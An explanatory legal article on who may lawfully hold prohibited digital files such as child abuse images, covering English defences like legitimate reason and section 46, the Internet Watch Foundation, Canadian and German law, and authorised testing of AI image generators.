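# Who may lawfully hold prohibited digital files: exemptions for researchers, investigators, journalists and AI auditors

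## Possession offences and the forms an exemption can take

A possession offence is a crime that a person commits just by having a prohibited item. The prosecution does not have to prove that the holder meant to do anything harmful with it. Drugs and firearms are familiar examples, but legislatures have also banned possession of a few kinds of digital file. The main ones are images and videos of child sexual abuse (CSAM, for child sexual abuse material), certain documents useful to terrorists and, under the British *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, AI models made or adapted to create abuse images. The offence covering AI models was not yet in force by August 2026.

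Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes an AI model work. Anyone who has a copy can run the model and alter it. The 2026 Act covers any "thing", including a program or information in electronic form, that is made or adapted to create abuse images. That wording seems wide enough to include model weights.

Some people have to hold prohibited files to do their jobs. Police officers seize them, courts keep them as evidence, hotline analysts open them to check reports from the public, and researchers study them or test the systems that produce them. A country that bans possession needs some way to exempt these people. Exemptions can take several forms, which differ considerably in how much protection they give and how early they give it.

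### Why having the file is a crime

Under the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, states agree to criminalise the possession of child pornography on a computer or storage device. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* makes the standard argument that possession stimulates demand for the material, so punishing everyone in the chain from producer to holder is an effective way to cut production. It also supports banning realistic images that involve no real child, because abusers might use them to draw children into abuse. A state joining the treaty may opt out of the ban on possession in whole or in part.

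In *R v John Smethurst* (2001), the English Court of Appeal held that the offence of making indecent photographs of children did not breach the rights to privacy and free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court held that the need to protect children from exploitation justified the offence.

The demand argument is stronger for some holders than for others. A researcher who receives a seized image from the police adds nothing to anyone's traffic or income, whereas one who downloads it from a trading site might. The basic offence does not distinguish between the two. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children*, prosecutors in England and Wales must prove that the accused had custody or control of the images, could access them and knew they had them. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the accused knew the images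 were indecent.

A jury convicted Novlett Robyn Williams, a senior Metropolitan Police officer, of possession under this rule. According to the Court of Appeal in *William & Ors v R* (2021), her sister sent her an unsolicited video of child abuse over WhatsApp in February 2018. Prosecutors did not allege that Williams had a sexual interest in the video or any sinister reason for having it. They argued that she had failed to report it because a report would put her sister at risk of arrest. Her sentence included 200 hours of unpaid work. Without exceptions, the same offence would apply to a detective who seizes a laptop containing such a video and the clerk who locks it in the evidence room.

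### In English law, a download is "making"

England has two main offences for indecent photographs of children. The Criminal Justice Act 1988 punishes possessing one, and the Protection of Children Act 1978 punishes the more serious offence of taking or making one. A researcher can easily commit the more serious offence without noticing, because the courts have read "making" to include creating a copy. They reason that a download creates a file that did not exist before. The Crown Prosecution Service counts opening an email attachment, saving an image to a directory and watching a live stream as making.

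Copying an image counts as making it only if the copying is deliberate. In *Regina v Smith, Regina v Jayson* (2002), the Court of Appeal required that the person know the image is, or is likely to be, an indecent photograph of a child. A copy that a device caches automatically does not put the device's owner in possession unless the owner knew of the cache.

An act classed as making rather than possession carries a higher maximum sentence, and the defence of "legitimate reason", which is open to people who possess an image, does not apply. A judge in *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000) described making as an offence "to which no defence whatever is available". In 2003 Parliament added a defence for people who need to make a copy to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, but it did not include academic study as such.

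Prosecutors choose between the two charges. The Crown Prosecution Service advises that making will often be the appropriate charge and describes the use of the possession offence as increasingly rare. Someone with a good reason for holding an image can therefore be charged with making it, and that reason is not a defence to the making charge.

### Legal and evidential burdens

In a criminal trial the prosecution normally has to make the jury sure of every part of the offence. A defence can shift some of this burden to the accused. If the accused bears a legal burden on a point, they must show that it is more likely true than not. If they bear only an evidential burden, they must raise the point with some evidence, and the prosecution must then disprove it.

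Suppose a man admits having a prohibited file but says he kept it only to report it, and he produces a half-written email to the police. The jurors think there is a 40% chance that he is telling the truth. (Real juries do not assign probabilities; the figure is for illustration.) Under a legal burden, they convict him because 40% is less than half. Under an evidential burden, the draft email is enough to raise the point, and the prosecution must then make the jurors sure that his story is false. They are not sure, so they acquit him. At 60%, he would be acquitted under either rule. The choice of burden therefore matters most to people whose account is plausible but poorly documented.

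Williams bore the legal burden of proving her defence, which was that she had not seen the video and had no cause to suspect what it was. The judge told the jury to acquit her if it was more probable than not that she first learned of the video on the Monday, when her sister rang from a police station, and to convict her if she had known about it over the weekend.

Prosecutors and police chiefs defend placing this burden on the holder in the Crown Prosecution Service's *Memorandum of Understanding*, arguing that it makes it significantly harder for abusers to pass off their collections as work. That seems right, since only the holder really knows why they have a file. But the burden falls just as heavily on an honest holder with few records, who would do well to write down their purpose before opening anything. British terrorism law uses the lighter, evidential burden for its defence of reasonable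 excuse.

### Five devices and one lecturer

A criminology lecturer might find one prohibited image online, knowingly download it to study it, and store it securely, as part of a project her university has approved. Whether this is a crime, and when she can find out, depends on the form of exemption the legislature has chosen for researchers.

A legislature might write the exemption into the definition of the offence, so that a person with a proper basis for holding the file never commits the crime. The Budapest Convention does this in Article 9, on child abuse images, which applies only to conduct "without right". The Council of Europe explains this as conduct without authority (legislative, executive, administrative, judicial, contractual or consensual) or outside the established defences. Under the treaty's hacking offence, for example, a tester who breaks into a computer system with the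 owner's permission acts with right. Abuse images have no owner who could give such permission, and the drafters left each state to work out its own exceptions, mentioning a possible defence for material of artistic, medical or scientific merit.

If a national statute made "without right" part of the crime, the prosecution would ordinarily have to prove that the lecturer had no right to hold the files. Police and prosecutors would have to consider this before arresting or charging her, although a court would make the final decision. She would find it hard to know whether the university's approval counted as authority. The drafters urged states to write these offences clearly enough for people to foresee what is criminal, and "without right" is not clear enough on its own.

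England relies more on defences based on purpose, such as legitimate reason. Under this approach, the lecturer's conduct still fits the definition of the crime, and her reason serves only as a defence. Police can arrest her and prosecutors can charge her before any court has ruled on it. At trial she must prove her reason on the balance of probabilities, and she can do so only if the charge is possession. A sincere motive may not be enough. Williams's sister, Jennifer Hodge, maintained that she had forwarded the video so that the abuser would be punished. The jury had to consider both whether her motive was genuine and whether it was objectively a legitimate reason, and it convicted her of distribution.

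Prosecutors have treated a defence as less than permission. When a Crown Court judge ordered them to copy 240 images so that a defendant and his lawyers could examine them, they refused. In a letter quoted by the Law Gazette, they wrote that a possible defence was not "a good and sufficient reason" to commit an offence. The Court of Appeal, in *Crown Prosecution Service v LR* (2010), found the refusal extraordinary and could not imagine anyone prosecuting an officer for obeying the order. The court was surely right about the risk in that case, but a lecturer has no court order to rely on.

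A legislature can also exempt named bodies. The strongest form of exemption takes the body outside the offence altogether. Under the 2026 Act, for example, an internet provider that merely transmits a user's data "does not commit an offence". British investigators have only a defence, which is weaker. Part 1 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 gives one to members of the Security Service and of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, who needed to make an image for their agency's work, and Parliament added the communications regulator, Ofcom, in 2023. The accused must prove both the connection with the body and the purpose. The lecturer does not belong to any of the named bodies, but if Ofcom engaged her to help with its online safety work, she would be covered for that work only.

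With advance authorisation, an official decides before the act whether to allow it. The 2026 Act allows the Secretary of State to create defences for people whom the government has authorised to test whether technology can produce prohibited material. The government may attach conditions to an authorisation and later suspend or withdraw it. In the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* of November 2025, the Home Office said the power was needed because existing law either blocked companies from testing whether an AI system could produce such images or exposed them to significant legal risk.

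This power does not help the lecturer, who wants to study an image and has no technology to test. Under a broader licensing scheme she would apply before downloading anything, so a refusal would end her project but would not leave her with a criminal record. She would also depend on an official who might be slow or dislike the research.

The remaining form of exemption leaves the offence unchanged and relies on prosecutors not to bring charges. In England, prosecutors must consider every case of this kind, because proceedings need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, which any Crown Prosecutor can give. They can decide case by case or announce in advance how they will use their discretion. They did the latter in the section 46 memorandum, an agreement with the police on copying abuse images to report or investigate them. Under it, police can give written authorities to people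 who often handle such images.

Nobody bears a formal burden of proof at this stage, but the holder must satisfy the authorities that they acted properly, which the lecturer probably could not do. The memorandum protects people whose professional duties bring them into contact with the material, and warns that those who seek it out without a legitimate duty will be liable to prosecution. She could still ask for leniency based on her circumstances, but the Crown Prosecution Service advises that the public interest will usually require prosecuting an adult for these offences.

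| Device | Who decides | When | Who must prove what | The lecturer's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit inside the offence ("without right") | Police and prosecutors provisionally, then the court | From arrest onwards, with the final answer at trial | Ordinarily, the prosecution proves that she had no right | No crime if the court accepts her university's approval as authority, but she cannot be certain beforehand |
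| Defence based on purpose | Magistrates or a jury | At trial | She proves her purpose (legal burden) or raises it with some evidence (evidential burden) | In England, she can argue legitimate reason against a possession charge but not against a making charge |
| Exemption for named bodies | The legislature, when it writes the list | Before the act, though a court may check at trial | For British investigators, the accused proves the connection with the body and the purpose | No protection unless a listed body such as Ofcom engages her |
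| Advance authorisation | A minister or official | Before the act | She shows that she had permission and kept to its conditions; the regulations settle the burden | Protected if a licence covers her study, which the 2026 power does not |
| Promise or discretion not to prosecute | Prosecutors, working with police | Usually at charge, sometimes before the act by written authority | No formal burden, but she must satisfy the authorities | Probably outside the section 46 memorandum, so she depends on a decision about her own case |

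## Legitimate reason: academic study of prohibited images

English law has no specific exemption for academics. A scholar who holds an abuse image has to rely on the defence of "legitimate reason", which Parliament put into two statutes without defining it. Section 1(4) of the *Protection of Children Act 1978* makes it a defence to distributing or showing indecent photographs of children, and to possessing them with a view to doing so. Section 160(2) of the *Criminal Justice Act 1988* makes it a defence to simple possession. Under both Acts the accused bears the legal burden of proving the defence. A 1997 law report in *The Independent* described the 1978 defence as protecting people whose possession of the photographs "was not prurient".

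Both Acts also protect a person who had not seen the image and had no cause to suspect that it was indecent. The 1988 Act adds a defence for someone who received the image without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. These defences rarely help researchers, who usually looked for the material and knew what it was.

Parliament has since reused the 1988 defences for extreme pornography, in 2008, and for obscene drawings, cartoons and other non-photographic images of children, in 2009. The *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 Explanatory Notes* and the notes to the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* both say that legitimate reason will cover people who can show that their "legitimate business" gives them a reason to have the image. Explanatory notes are not law, but this wording suggests that the government was thinking of people whose work involves the material. An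 independent scholar would find it harder to fit that description. Antoniou (2013), in *Possession of prohibited images of children*, used the case law on extreme pornography to interpret the offence covering drawings, because the two offences have so much in common.

The part of the Serious Crime Act 2015 headed *Protection of children and others* bans possession of written advice on abusing children sexually, and again allows a defence of legitimate reason. The offence carries up to three years in prison. It will also cover advice on creating abuse images once the relevant sections of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* come into force. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026) mentions a guide, found in May 2023, to building AI models from existing abuse images. A researcher could plead legitimate reason for keeping a copy of that guide,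 but not for keeping a model built by following it, because the 2026 Act has a separate offence for image-generators that does not allow this defence.

### *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions*

The leading case on research began at Bristol magistrates' court in May 1999. *Child porn lecturer fined* (Smith, 1999) reports that, after a four-day trial, the magistrate convicted Anthony Atkins, a 36-year-old specialist in English literature who had lectured at Bristol University, on ten counts of possession. The magistrate ordered him to pay £3,350 in fines and costs and told him to report to the police for the sex offenders register. Atkins had said that he was doing research, but the magistrate found that he was not conducting "honest and straightforward research into child pornography".

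Atkins appealed, and in 2000 the High Court quashed a possession conviction on grounds unrelated to scholarship. His browser had automatically stored images in a hidden cache that he did not know existed. The court in *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions; Goodland v Director of Public Prosecutions* compared this to having a bag with a gun in it. A person can be guilty of possessing the gun without ever looking inside, but only if they know they have the bag.

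The prosecution also argued that "making" covered even unintentional copying. Lord Justice Simon Brown rejected this, partly because prosecutors could then prove the more serious crime of making with the same facts that prove possession. Following an earlier decision, he accepted that intentional copying was making.

The court did not need to rule on research, because the magistrate had already rejected Atkins's account. The judges were still asked for guidance, and Simon Brown gave it in a passage that the Court of Appeal later quoted at length in *Toure, R v* (2019). He said that whether a reason is legitimate is purely a question of fact for the magistrate or jury in each case. Where the claimed reason is research, they must decide whether the defendant is someone "of unhealthy interests" who is only pretending to do research, or "a genuine researcher with no alternative but to have this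 sort of unpleasant material". He added that courts may be sceptical and should not accept the defence too readily.

It is unclear how a court should treat a sincere scholar who could have answered her question from police statistics or written descriptions, or someone who has both a book contract and a sexual interest in the images. Courts decide each case on its own facts, so one researcher's acquittal does not establish that another may do the same thing, and there is no list of approved methods.

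*Toure* settled part of this. Houlematou Toure, a campaigner against human rights abuses in Guinea, received a video of child abuse over WhatsApp in 2016. More than a year later she sent it to friends, she said, to convince them that such abuse happened in Britain too. The trial judge told the jury to consider whether this was really her reason and, if so, whether it was legitimate. Her own belief that it was legitimate did not decide the second question, on which the jurors were to set "the standards for society". They convicted her, and the judge gave her a 12-month conditional discharge, meaning she would not be punished unless she offended again within the year.

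The trial judge, using research as his example, said a jury might well accept that a student writing a PhD on child abuse had a legitimate reason to hold images, but might reject the same claim from someone with no university or course who was "just sort of interested". The Court of Appeal approved his directions. So a researcher can convince the jury that she is telling the truth and still be convicted, though a university post probably helps her. The Court of Appeal also restated the *Atkins* contrast without the words "no alternative", and treated *Atkins* as mainly about whether the researcher was genuine. It did not say whether necessity is still a requirement, so it is safer for a researcher to assume that it is.

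### Why downloading falls outside the defence

The legitimate reason defence covers possession, showing and distribution. Section 1(4) does not apply to making a photograph, which the 1978 Act lists in a separate paragraph, together with taking one.

The history of the wording probably explains why this offence has no defence of legitimate reason. In 1978 the paragraph covered only taking an indecent photograph or permitting someone to take one. No researcher needs to photograph a child being abused, so the lack of a research defence did not matter. Parliament added the words "or to make" with effect from February 1995, in the same amendments that extended the Act to pseudo-photographs (images that look like photographs but may be computer-made). In *R v Bowden*, decided in 1999 and reported in The Independent, the Court of Appeal then held that downloading or printing an image could amount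 to making one. This extended the offence to people who save abuse images, still without a defence of legitimate reason.

The gap seems to have begun as an accident, but Parliament has had chances to close it. It widened the exceptions for making in 2003 and again in 2023, yet the current text of the 1978 Act, *Indecent photographs of children*, still has none for research. Under the 2003 exception, a criminologist might argue that she had to copy an image to prevent crime, but she would have to prove that the copying was necessary for that purpose.

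Making the images carries up to ten years in prison, and possessing them up to five. When Parliament created the possession offence in 1988, the maximum penalty was a fine.

In practice, the defence works much better for printed photographs than for digital files. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) treats displaying an image on a computer as making it, so a researcher could commit the offence of making an image without downloading anything. If a colleague gives her a disc of images, she possesses them, and she makes a new one each time she knowingly opens a file. Under *R v Harrison*, a 2008 case that the CPS also cites, even pictures that pop up automatically on a pornographic site can count as images the viewer has made.

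Legitimate reason is a defence to distributing an image but not to downloading one, which is odd because distribution sounds worse. The criminology lecturer's position would be roughly as follows.

| What the lecturer does | Offence she risks | Can she plead legitimate reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a printed abuse photograph from an old archive | Possession | Yes |
| Knowingly downloads an abuse photograph | Possession and making | Only for possession |
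| Opens an abuse photograph on a disc that a colleague gave her | Possession and making | Only for possession |
| Shows a printed photograph to a co-author | Possession and showing | Yes |
| Downloads an obscene cartoon of an imaginary child | Possession of a prohibited image | Yes |
| Downloads a text-only abuse manual | Possession of the manual | Yes |

The cartoon is safer for a scholar to study because the 2009 offence covers only possession. AI-generated images can fall under either that offence or the 1978 Act. Prosecutors are told to treat an image as a pseudo-photograph if it would look like a photograph when printed, and the making offence then applies. A scholar who studies AI-generated abuse images therefore loses her defence once they look like photographs. A tracing of a real photograph also counts as a photograph under the 1978 Act, which includes images derived from photographs.

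The case of Christopher Bagley, a professor of social work at Southampton University, shows how the gap affects someone whose account the court does not reject. According to Times Higher Education, police seized 11 floppy disks from his home and office, containing 94 pornographic images, mainly of men with boys. He pleaded guilty to 16 counts of making, but said he had needed the pictures for a study of child sexual abuse. After a two-day hearing on that question in 2004, the judge said he was not satisfied that Bagley's motive was self-gratification rather than genuine research. Bagley's purpose reduced his sentence to a three-year conditional discharge, but the conviction stood.

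Nothing in the current Acts prevents the same thing from happening now. The Crown Prosecution Service still lists legitimate reason as a defence to distribution and possession only, and it recommends the possession charge mainly for clear cases, such as printed images or files saved in a labelled folder. A prosecutor could charge a researcher with possession so that she could raise the defence, but the guidance contains no instruction to do so.

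### Research claims that failed

In May 2003, the musician Pete Townshend accepted a police caution, a formal warning that requires an admission of guilt. He had used a credit card to enter a website advertising child abuse images, and said he was doing research as a campaigner against such material and as someone who believed he had been abused as a child. After a four-month investigation, police said he did not possess any downloaded images, but that neither research nor curiosity was a defence to accessing them. His name went on the sex offenders register for five years, and no court tested his explanation.

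The actor Chris Langham told the jury at his 2007 trial at Maidstone Crown Court that he had downloaded abuse videos as research for a character in a television comedy, and spoke of having been abused as a boy. The jury convicted him on 15 counts of making indecent photographs. The judge sentenced him to ten months in prison, which the Court of Appeal reduced to six. Because he was charged with making the photographs, he could not use the defence of legitimate reason. He could have raised it on a possession charge, but it seems unlikely that he would have persuaded the jury that a comedy role was a good enough reason to hold videos of real abuse.

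Other defendants could cite an academic project. A law student at the University of Hull downloaded 52 indecent images and said he had used them to win the trust of sex offenders he hoped to interview for a postgraduate thesis. Connelly reported in *Jailed* that the student had not told his supervisor about the plan. The judge said the student had "lied his head off" and sent him to prison for 12 months.

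Bagley had not told his university either. A spokesman said nobody had ever informed it of any research requiring illegal images. The judge still gave him the benefit of the doubt, so secrecy does not always defeat a claim. But it leaves the researcher without the most useful evidence, a record that somebody else knew the purpose before the police arrived.

Politicians in two other countries also said they were making their own inquiries. Jörg Tauss, a Social Democrat member of the German parliament who worked on media and internet policy, said he had obtained abuse images to investigate how people were trading them. In May 2010 a regional court in Karlsruhe rejected his argument that he had acted as part of his parliamentary work and gave him a suspended sentence of 15 months. The subject was close to his job, but nobody had assigned him to collect the images, and an MP can make policy on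 them without collecting them.

In August 2025 Copenhagen City Court sentenced Henrik Sass Larsen, a former Danish business minister, to four months in prison for possessing thousands of abuse images and videos. He admitted having them, but said he had received a video of his own abuse as a small child and was trying to find out who was responsible. The court did not accept this as grounds for acquittal. Even a sympathetic listener might ask why the search needed so many files, and why he did not leave it to the police.

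These cases are not a fair sample of people who study abuse images, because a researcher who works with the police and has her university's approval is unlikely to be arrested and appear in the news. We therefore can't use the failed claims to estimate how often people lie about doing research, but people who have been caught do give this explanation, and courts have reason to check it.

### Canada and Germany cover the act of obtaining

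Canada's defence is wider in that it covers every offence in section 163.1 of its Criminal Code, including making and accessing as well as possession, so the lecturer could use it for the download itself. Under section 163.1(6), a court may not convict if the act had a legitimate purpose related to the administration of justice, science, medicine, education or art, and did not pose an undue risk of harm to people under 18.

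The accused also bears a lighter burden. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), which concerned an earlier version of the defences, the Supreme Court of Canada held that the accused only has to point to facts capable of supporting the defence. The prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The court upheld most of the possession ban in the same judgment, so it evidently considered generous defences compatible with a strict offence.

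The Supreme Court explained the present wording in *R v Katigbak* (2011). The defendant had collected hundreds of abuse images and videos over several years, and said he was preparing an art exhibition about the exploitation of children. The trial judge acquitted him, but the Ontario Court of Appeal substituted convictions. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because neither court had applied the right test. Under that test, the accused must have had a genuine, good-faith reason. A reasonable person must also be able to see a connection between what he did and his stated purpose, and between that purpose and one of the protected fields.

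The Canadian test resembles the one in *Toure* in that sincerity alone is not enough. But an English jury decides whether the reason was good enough by society's standards, while a Canadian court looks for a real link to science, art or another listed field and does not have to judge the project's value. The Canadian defence can also fail because of a risk of harm, which under *Katigbak* must be significant and objectively ascertainable. A researcher who paid an abuse site for images might fail on that ground even with an excellent research plan.

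Germany's exception depends on the holder's duties. Under section 184b(5) of the Criminal Code, retrieving, obtaining or possessing abuse images is not an offence if the act is otherwise lawful and serves exclusively to carry out state tasks, tasks agreed with a competent public authority, or official or professional duties. Because the exception covers obtaining an image as well as possessing it, German law has no equivalent of the English gap.

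The words "exclusively" and "duties" make the exception narrow. A forensic expert instructed by a court easily falls within it. An academic with a specific research commission has a good argument, but one who chose the topic herself might struggle to show that her post required her to obtain the images, as Tauss failed to show that his did. The lecturer would therefore be better off under Canadian law if the project was her own idea, but might do as well in Germany if a public authority had asked her to do it.

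### Should the exemption be wider?

Gillespie, in *Child Pornography*, writes that the present law both under-criminalises and over-criminalises. Criminalising downloads for genuine research is plausibly an example of over-criminalisation, but Parliament has serious reasons to be cautious.

The most important objection is the harm to the children in the images. They did not agree to the recording and cannot agree to its use in a study, and many will be alive and know that strangers are still looking at them. Viewing the images is just as much of an intrusion when the motive is good. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to view images only where strictly necessary, because viewing them otherwise "only compounds the original offending". Prosecutors normally use a written description by the police to decide whether to bring charges. If they can do that, many academics could work from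 descriptions too.

The other worry is that offenders would use the exemption as cover. Dearden (2020), in *Former Oxford University lecturer who wrote about ‘ethics of child pornography’ jailed*, reported on Peter King, whom police had cautioned for accessing illegal material while he was writing a paper on the ethics of child pornography, published in 2007. More than a decade after the caution, police found almost 3,000 indecent images in his possession, and he went to prison. His case shows that a real publication is weak evidence of why a person holds other illegal material, though it does not prove that the paper was a pretext.

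Supporters of a wider exemption reply that material is harder to combat if nobody studies it. A defence lawyer in Tasmania made this argument in a case reported in The Examiner's *ethical claim on child porn*. She said that people needed to study such material to treat paedophilia or challenge ideas about it, and asked of her client, who published his own research and had no formal qualifications, "Why not him?" Britain's ban on abuse manuals offers some support for the general point, since somebody had to read the manuals before ministers could know what the law was missing. According to the government's *Fact sheet* (2015), officers at the Child Exploitation and Online Protection Centre, part of the National Crime Agency, drew attention to detailed manuals that the existing law might not cover.

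But those readers were police staff. The example shows that society needs some people to examine the material, but not that academics need their own copies. Academics have the strongest case for access when their work cannot be done from descriptions, such as checking whether software correctly recognises new abuse images. The case is weak for literary or ethical studies, whose arguments rarely depend on seeing another image.

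There is also a fairly good reason not to exempt him, which is that nobody had checked him beforehand. The risk that research is a pretext is greatest when a defendant first explains himself after an arrest. Parliament could extend the legitimate reason defence to making images, but only for projects that a university ethics committee and a public authority had approved in advance. That would not have helped Bagley or the Hull student, neither of whom had permission. It would help the lecturer, who at present has no research defence to the charge that prosecutors are most likely to bring. Advance approval would not itself protect the child in the picture, so the approving body would also have to apply the stricter half of the *Atkins* test and refuse any project that could be done without the images.

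## Investigating crime: the section 46 memorandum and the Internet Watch Foundation

In *R v Bowden*, the Court of Appeal held that copying an abuse image amounts to making one. The ruling applied to police officers as well as suspects, so an officer who copied a suspect's hard disk would therefore be making every abuse image on it. This problem led Parliament to create a defence for investigators in 2003, according to *Our MOU, the law and assessing content* by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British hotline that assesses reports of abuse images and has them removed.

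Other people could come across indecent images of children at work and have no safe way to deal with them. In the High Court case *O Ltd v Z* (Lindsay, 2005), a software company had hired a computer expert to search a former employee's machines for its programs. The expert's firm found more than 200 such images in one folder. Keeping them could be possession, returning them to the employee could be distribution, and deleting them could destroy evidence of a crime. The firm sealed the material in evidence bags and wrote to a judge.

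The search took place around early 2003, before Parliament passed the new defence. In February 2005 Lindsay finally told the expert to give prosecutors a copy of the images and deposit the originals with the court.

### What section 46 excuses

Section 46 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 added section 1B to the Protection of Children Act 1978. Under section 1B, a person who makes an indecent photograph of a child is not guilty if making it was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world. The defendant bears the legal burden of proving this. Anyone can plead the defence, including an office IT manager or an expert working for an accused person.

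The copying must have been necessary as well as done for a good purpose. Suppose an IT manager finds an abuse image on an employee's laptop and copies the folder of 300 images to a memory stick to examine at home. Even if he sincerely wants to catch the employee, he would struggle to prove that he needed to make 300 copies, because he could have locked the laptop in a cupboard and called the police.

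The current text of *Indecent photographs of children* extends the section's protection for intelligence officers to the Secret Intelligence Service, whose officers must also prove that they needed to make the image. The *Online Safety Act 2023* set an easier test for people working for Ofcom, who need only prove that they made the image for the purposes of the regulator's online safety work. An Ofcom contractor who made more copies than she needed might therefore have a defence that an intelligence officer would not. Parliament also left the word "necessary" out of the matching defences for AI image-generators in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

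Section 1B is a defence only to making an image. A person who copies an image, keeps it overnight and then sends it to the police has made, possessed and distributed it. Section 1B can excuse the copying, but they need the separate defence of legitimate reason for the possession and distribution. They would have to prove both defences, though it would be odd for a jury to accept one and reject the other on the same facts.

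### The memorandum, factor by factor

In March 2004 the Home Office minister Paul Goggins told the Commons that there was no central guidance on these offences. He said the government was working with police chiefs and prosecutors on a memorandum about the new defence, and had consulted representatives of internet providers (Hansard, 2004). The first version appeared that year. Max Hill, then Director of Public Prosecutions, and Deputy Chief Constable Ian Critchley signed the current one in November 2022.

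The section 46 memorandum is mainly for people who run or work on communications networks and may have to handle abuse images at work. It lists the factors that police and prosecutors will weigh when somebody says they copied an image to deal with a crime.

The first is how the person came to make the image. Anyone who made it knowingly must show that they did so in the course of an identified role or duty, such as answering complaints or investigating misuse of a computer system. Section 1B contains no such requirement. The memorandum also protects people, including ordinary members of the public, who discover a crime by accident and make a copy to report it.

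Police and prosecutors then look at how quickly the person reported the image, and to whom. They set no deadline, but any delay must be reasonable, and nobody may hold back a report to obstruct an investigation. In a large company, several employees may handle an image before it leaves the company, and each answers only for their own actions and good faith.

Storing the image securely and restricting access to it counts in the person's favour. Keeping a personal copy without needing one, or sending the image to people who have no reason to see it, may lead to an investigation.

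The person should also make as few copies as the task allows. Someone who reports an image on a website does not need to look through the rest of the site. Prosecutors accept that more copying may be justified if the data is about to disappear. A professional securing evidence may take reasonable steps to preserve relevant logs, mailboxes and copies of whole disks.

Finally, the person must have acted reasonably. Prosecution is likely if they deliberately ignored safeguards, went out of their way to find images for an inappropriate reason, or appointed themselves an investigator "as cover for abuse". Elsewhere in the memorandum, the signatories call vigilantism unhelpful and do not limit their threat of prosecution to people who use it as cover. The narrower passage may not cover a sincere amateur, but it would be unwise to rely on it because the broader warning does.

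The signatories expect large organisations to have written procedures. A small firm may manage without them, but its staff must still be able to show what they did and why.

### How much protection the memorandum gives

If the factors support the defence, prosecutors will normally conclude that section 1B applies and that there is not enough evidence to prosecute. If the defence fails for some exceptional reason, they may still decide that charging someone who was doing a legitimate job would not be in the public interest. Neither decision gives the person immunity. At trial, the jury would apply the Act, which requires the defendant to prove necessity. A defendant who had followed the memorandum closely could ask the judge to stop the case as unfair, but by then the police would probably have arrested them and taken their computers.

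A specific written authority is the closest thing in the memorandum to a licence, because the holder has it before opening a file and it protects against investigation as well as charge. An officer acting for a chief officer or for the National Crime Agency can issue one to a person, a department or an organisation, for a single investigation or for continuing work such as a national image database. The work must be for investigating or preventing image offences, or for preserving evidence. According to the Crown Prosecution Service, people who keep to the conditions will not face a criminal investigation. Anyone who wilfully goes outside the authority's terms loses this protection.

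Police may also respond to a minor mistake with advice instead of a prosecution. If the person ignores the advice and the problem recurs, prosecutors will take that into account.

### A moderator and a volunteer

Two imaginary cases illustrate the factors. In the first, a moderator at a small British photo-sharing company receives a complaint that a user has posted an abuse image. She opens the image, saves one copy and reports it to the IWF. (At an American company she would normally report to NCMEC, the US clearing house.) In the second, a retired programmer with no connection to the police spends his evenings searching forums for abusers. He saves what he finds and eventually sends the police a file of evidence.

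| Factor | The moderator | The volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Her job includes handling complaints | He gave himself the task |
| Speed of reporting | The same afternoon | After six weeks |
| Storage | A restricted company folder, with a log of who opened it | His own laptop |
| Copies | One image | 400 images from several forums |
| Conduct | She follows the company's procedure | He ignores police advice to send web addresses only |

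The moderator faces little legal risk. She knew from the complaint what the picture probably showed, so opening it and saving it each counted as knowingly "making" the image. But she had to look at the picture to check the complaint, and she kept one copy as evidence because the user might delete the post. Her position would be weaker if she had emailed the image to five colleagues for a second opinion, or taken it home.

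The volunteer's best argument is that section 1B does not require a professional role. If a jury believes that he wanted to expose abusers, he has proved his purpose. He must still prove that he needed to make the copies, and for most of the 400 he could have sent the police a web address. He might prove this for a few posts that were about to disappear, which would give him a defence to those charges but leave him with convictions on the rest.

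Police searching the laptop of a volunteer who really does find abusers would see much the same thing as on an offender's, which is a reason for the rule even though it may seem harsh. The state also limits which of its own staff may investigate, and it would be strange to give a volunteer more freedom than they have. The Home Office's *Criminal investigations* (2025) tells criminal investigators in Immigration Enforcement that they lack the training for these offences and must not actively investigate them. If they are unsure whether something is indecent, they must discuss it with a manager and never forward it.

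### Academics who report nothing

The criminology lecturer could argue that her research helps prevent crime, and section 1B does not limit "prevention" to a particular crime or offender. But she would again struggle to prove necessity.

The memorandum is less helpful to the researcher because its signatories assume that anyone who copies an image to prevent or investigate crime intends a report to follow. If she studies images that the police already hold, she has nothing to report. If she finds new images and reports them promptly, she can justify making the first copy, but not keeping a research archive afterwards.

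She would be better off with a written authority, and some projects could plausibly qualify for one. If her university were helping the police test software that detects abuse images, an officer could treat the copying as work to detect offences. A study of how abuse images have changed since the 1990s would be much harder to fit within the conditions.

Ministers have doubted that the existing exceptions reach far beyond investigation. When they asked the House of Lords for the power to authorise AI testing, they said that public safety organisations, as well as developers, faced "significant legal jeopardy", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Such testing aims to prevent crime, so it might seem to fall within section 1B. If public safety organisations could not safely rely on that section, a lone academic should not assume that she can.

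### What the Internet Watch Foundation may do

The IWF runs a hotline through which the public and companies can report abuse images. It also searches for such images itself, which the memorandum accepts as part of its role. Its analysts assess every report by hand and grade the images using the categories that courts use in sentencing. Category A covers the most serious material, including penetrative sexual activity and sadism. Category B covers other sexual activity, and category C covers any other indecent images.

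IWF analysts judge the material on behalf of British police forces. They apply British law wherever the image came from. A report to the IWF under its procedures counts as a report to the relevant authority, so the moderator does not need to contact the police separately. If the material is on a British server, the IWF works with the provider and the police to take it down and, where necessary, helps to find the person who distributed it. If the server is abroad, the IWF works where possible with foreign hotlines and police.

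The IWF may keep as many images as it needs for its role. The memorandum gives three examples, though it does not limit the IWF to them:

- Training people in the internet industry who have to deal with abuse images at work.
- Grading and hashing images from the Child Abuse Image Database. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, which lets a company recognise a known image without holding a copy.
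- Training classifiers, which are programs that learn from graded images to recognise ones that nobody has seen before.

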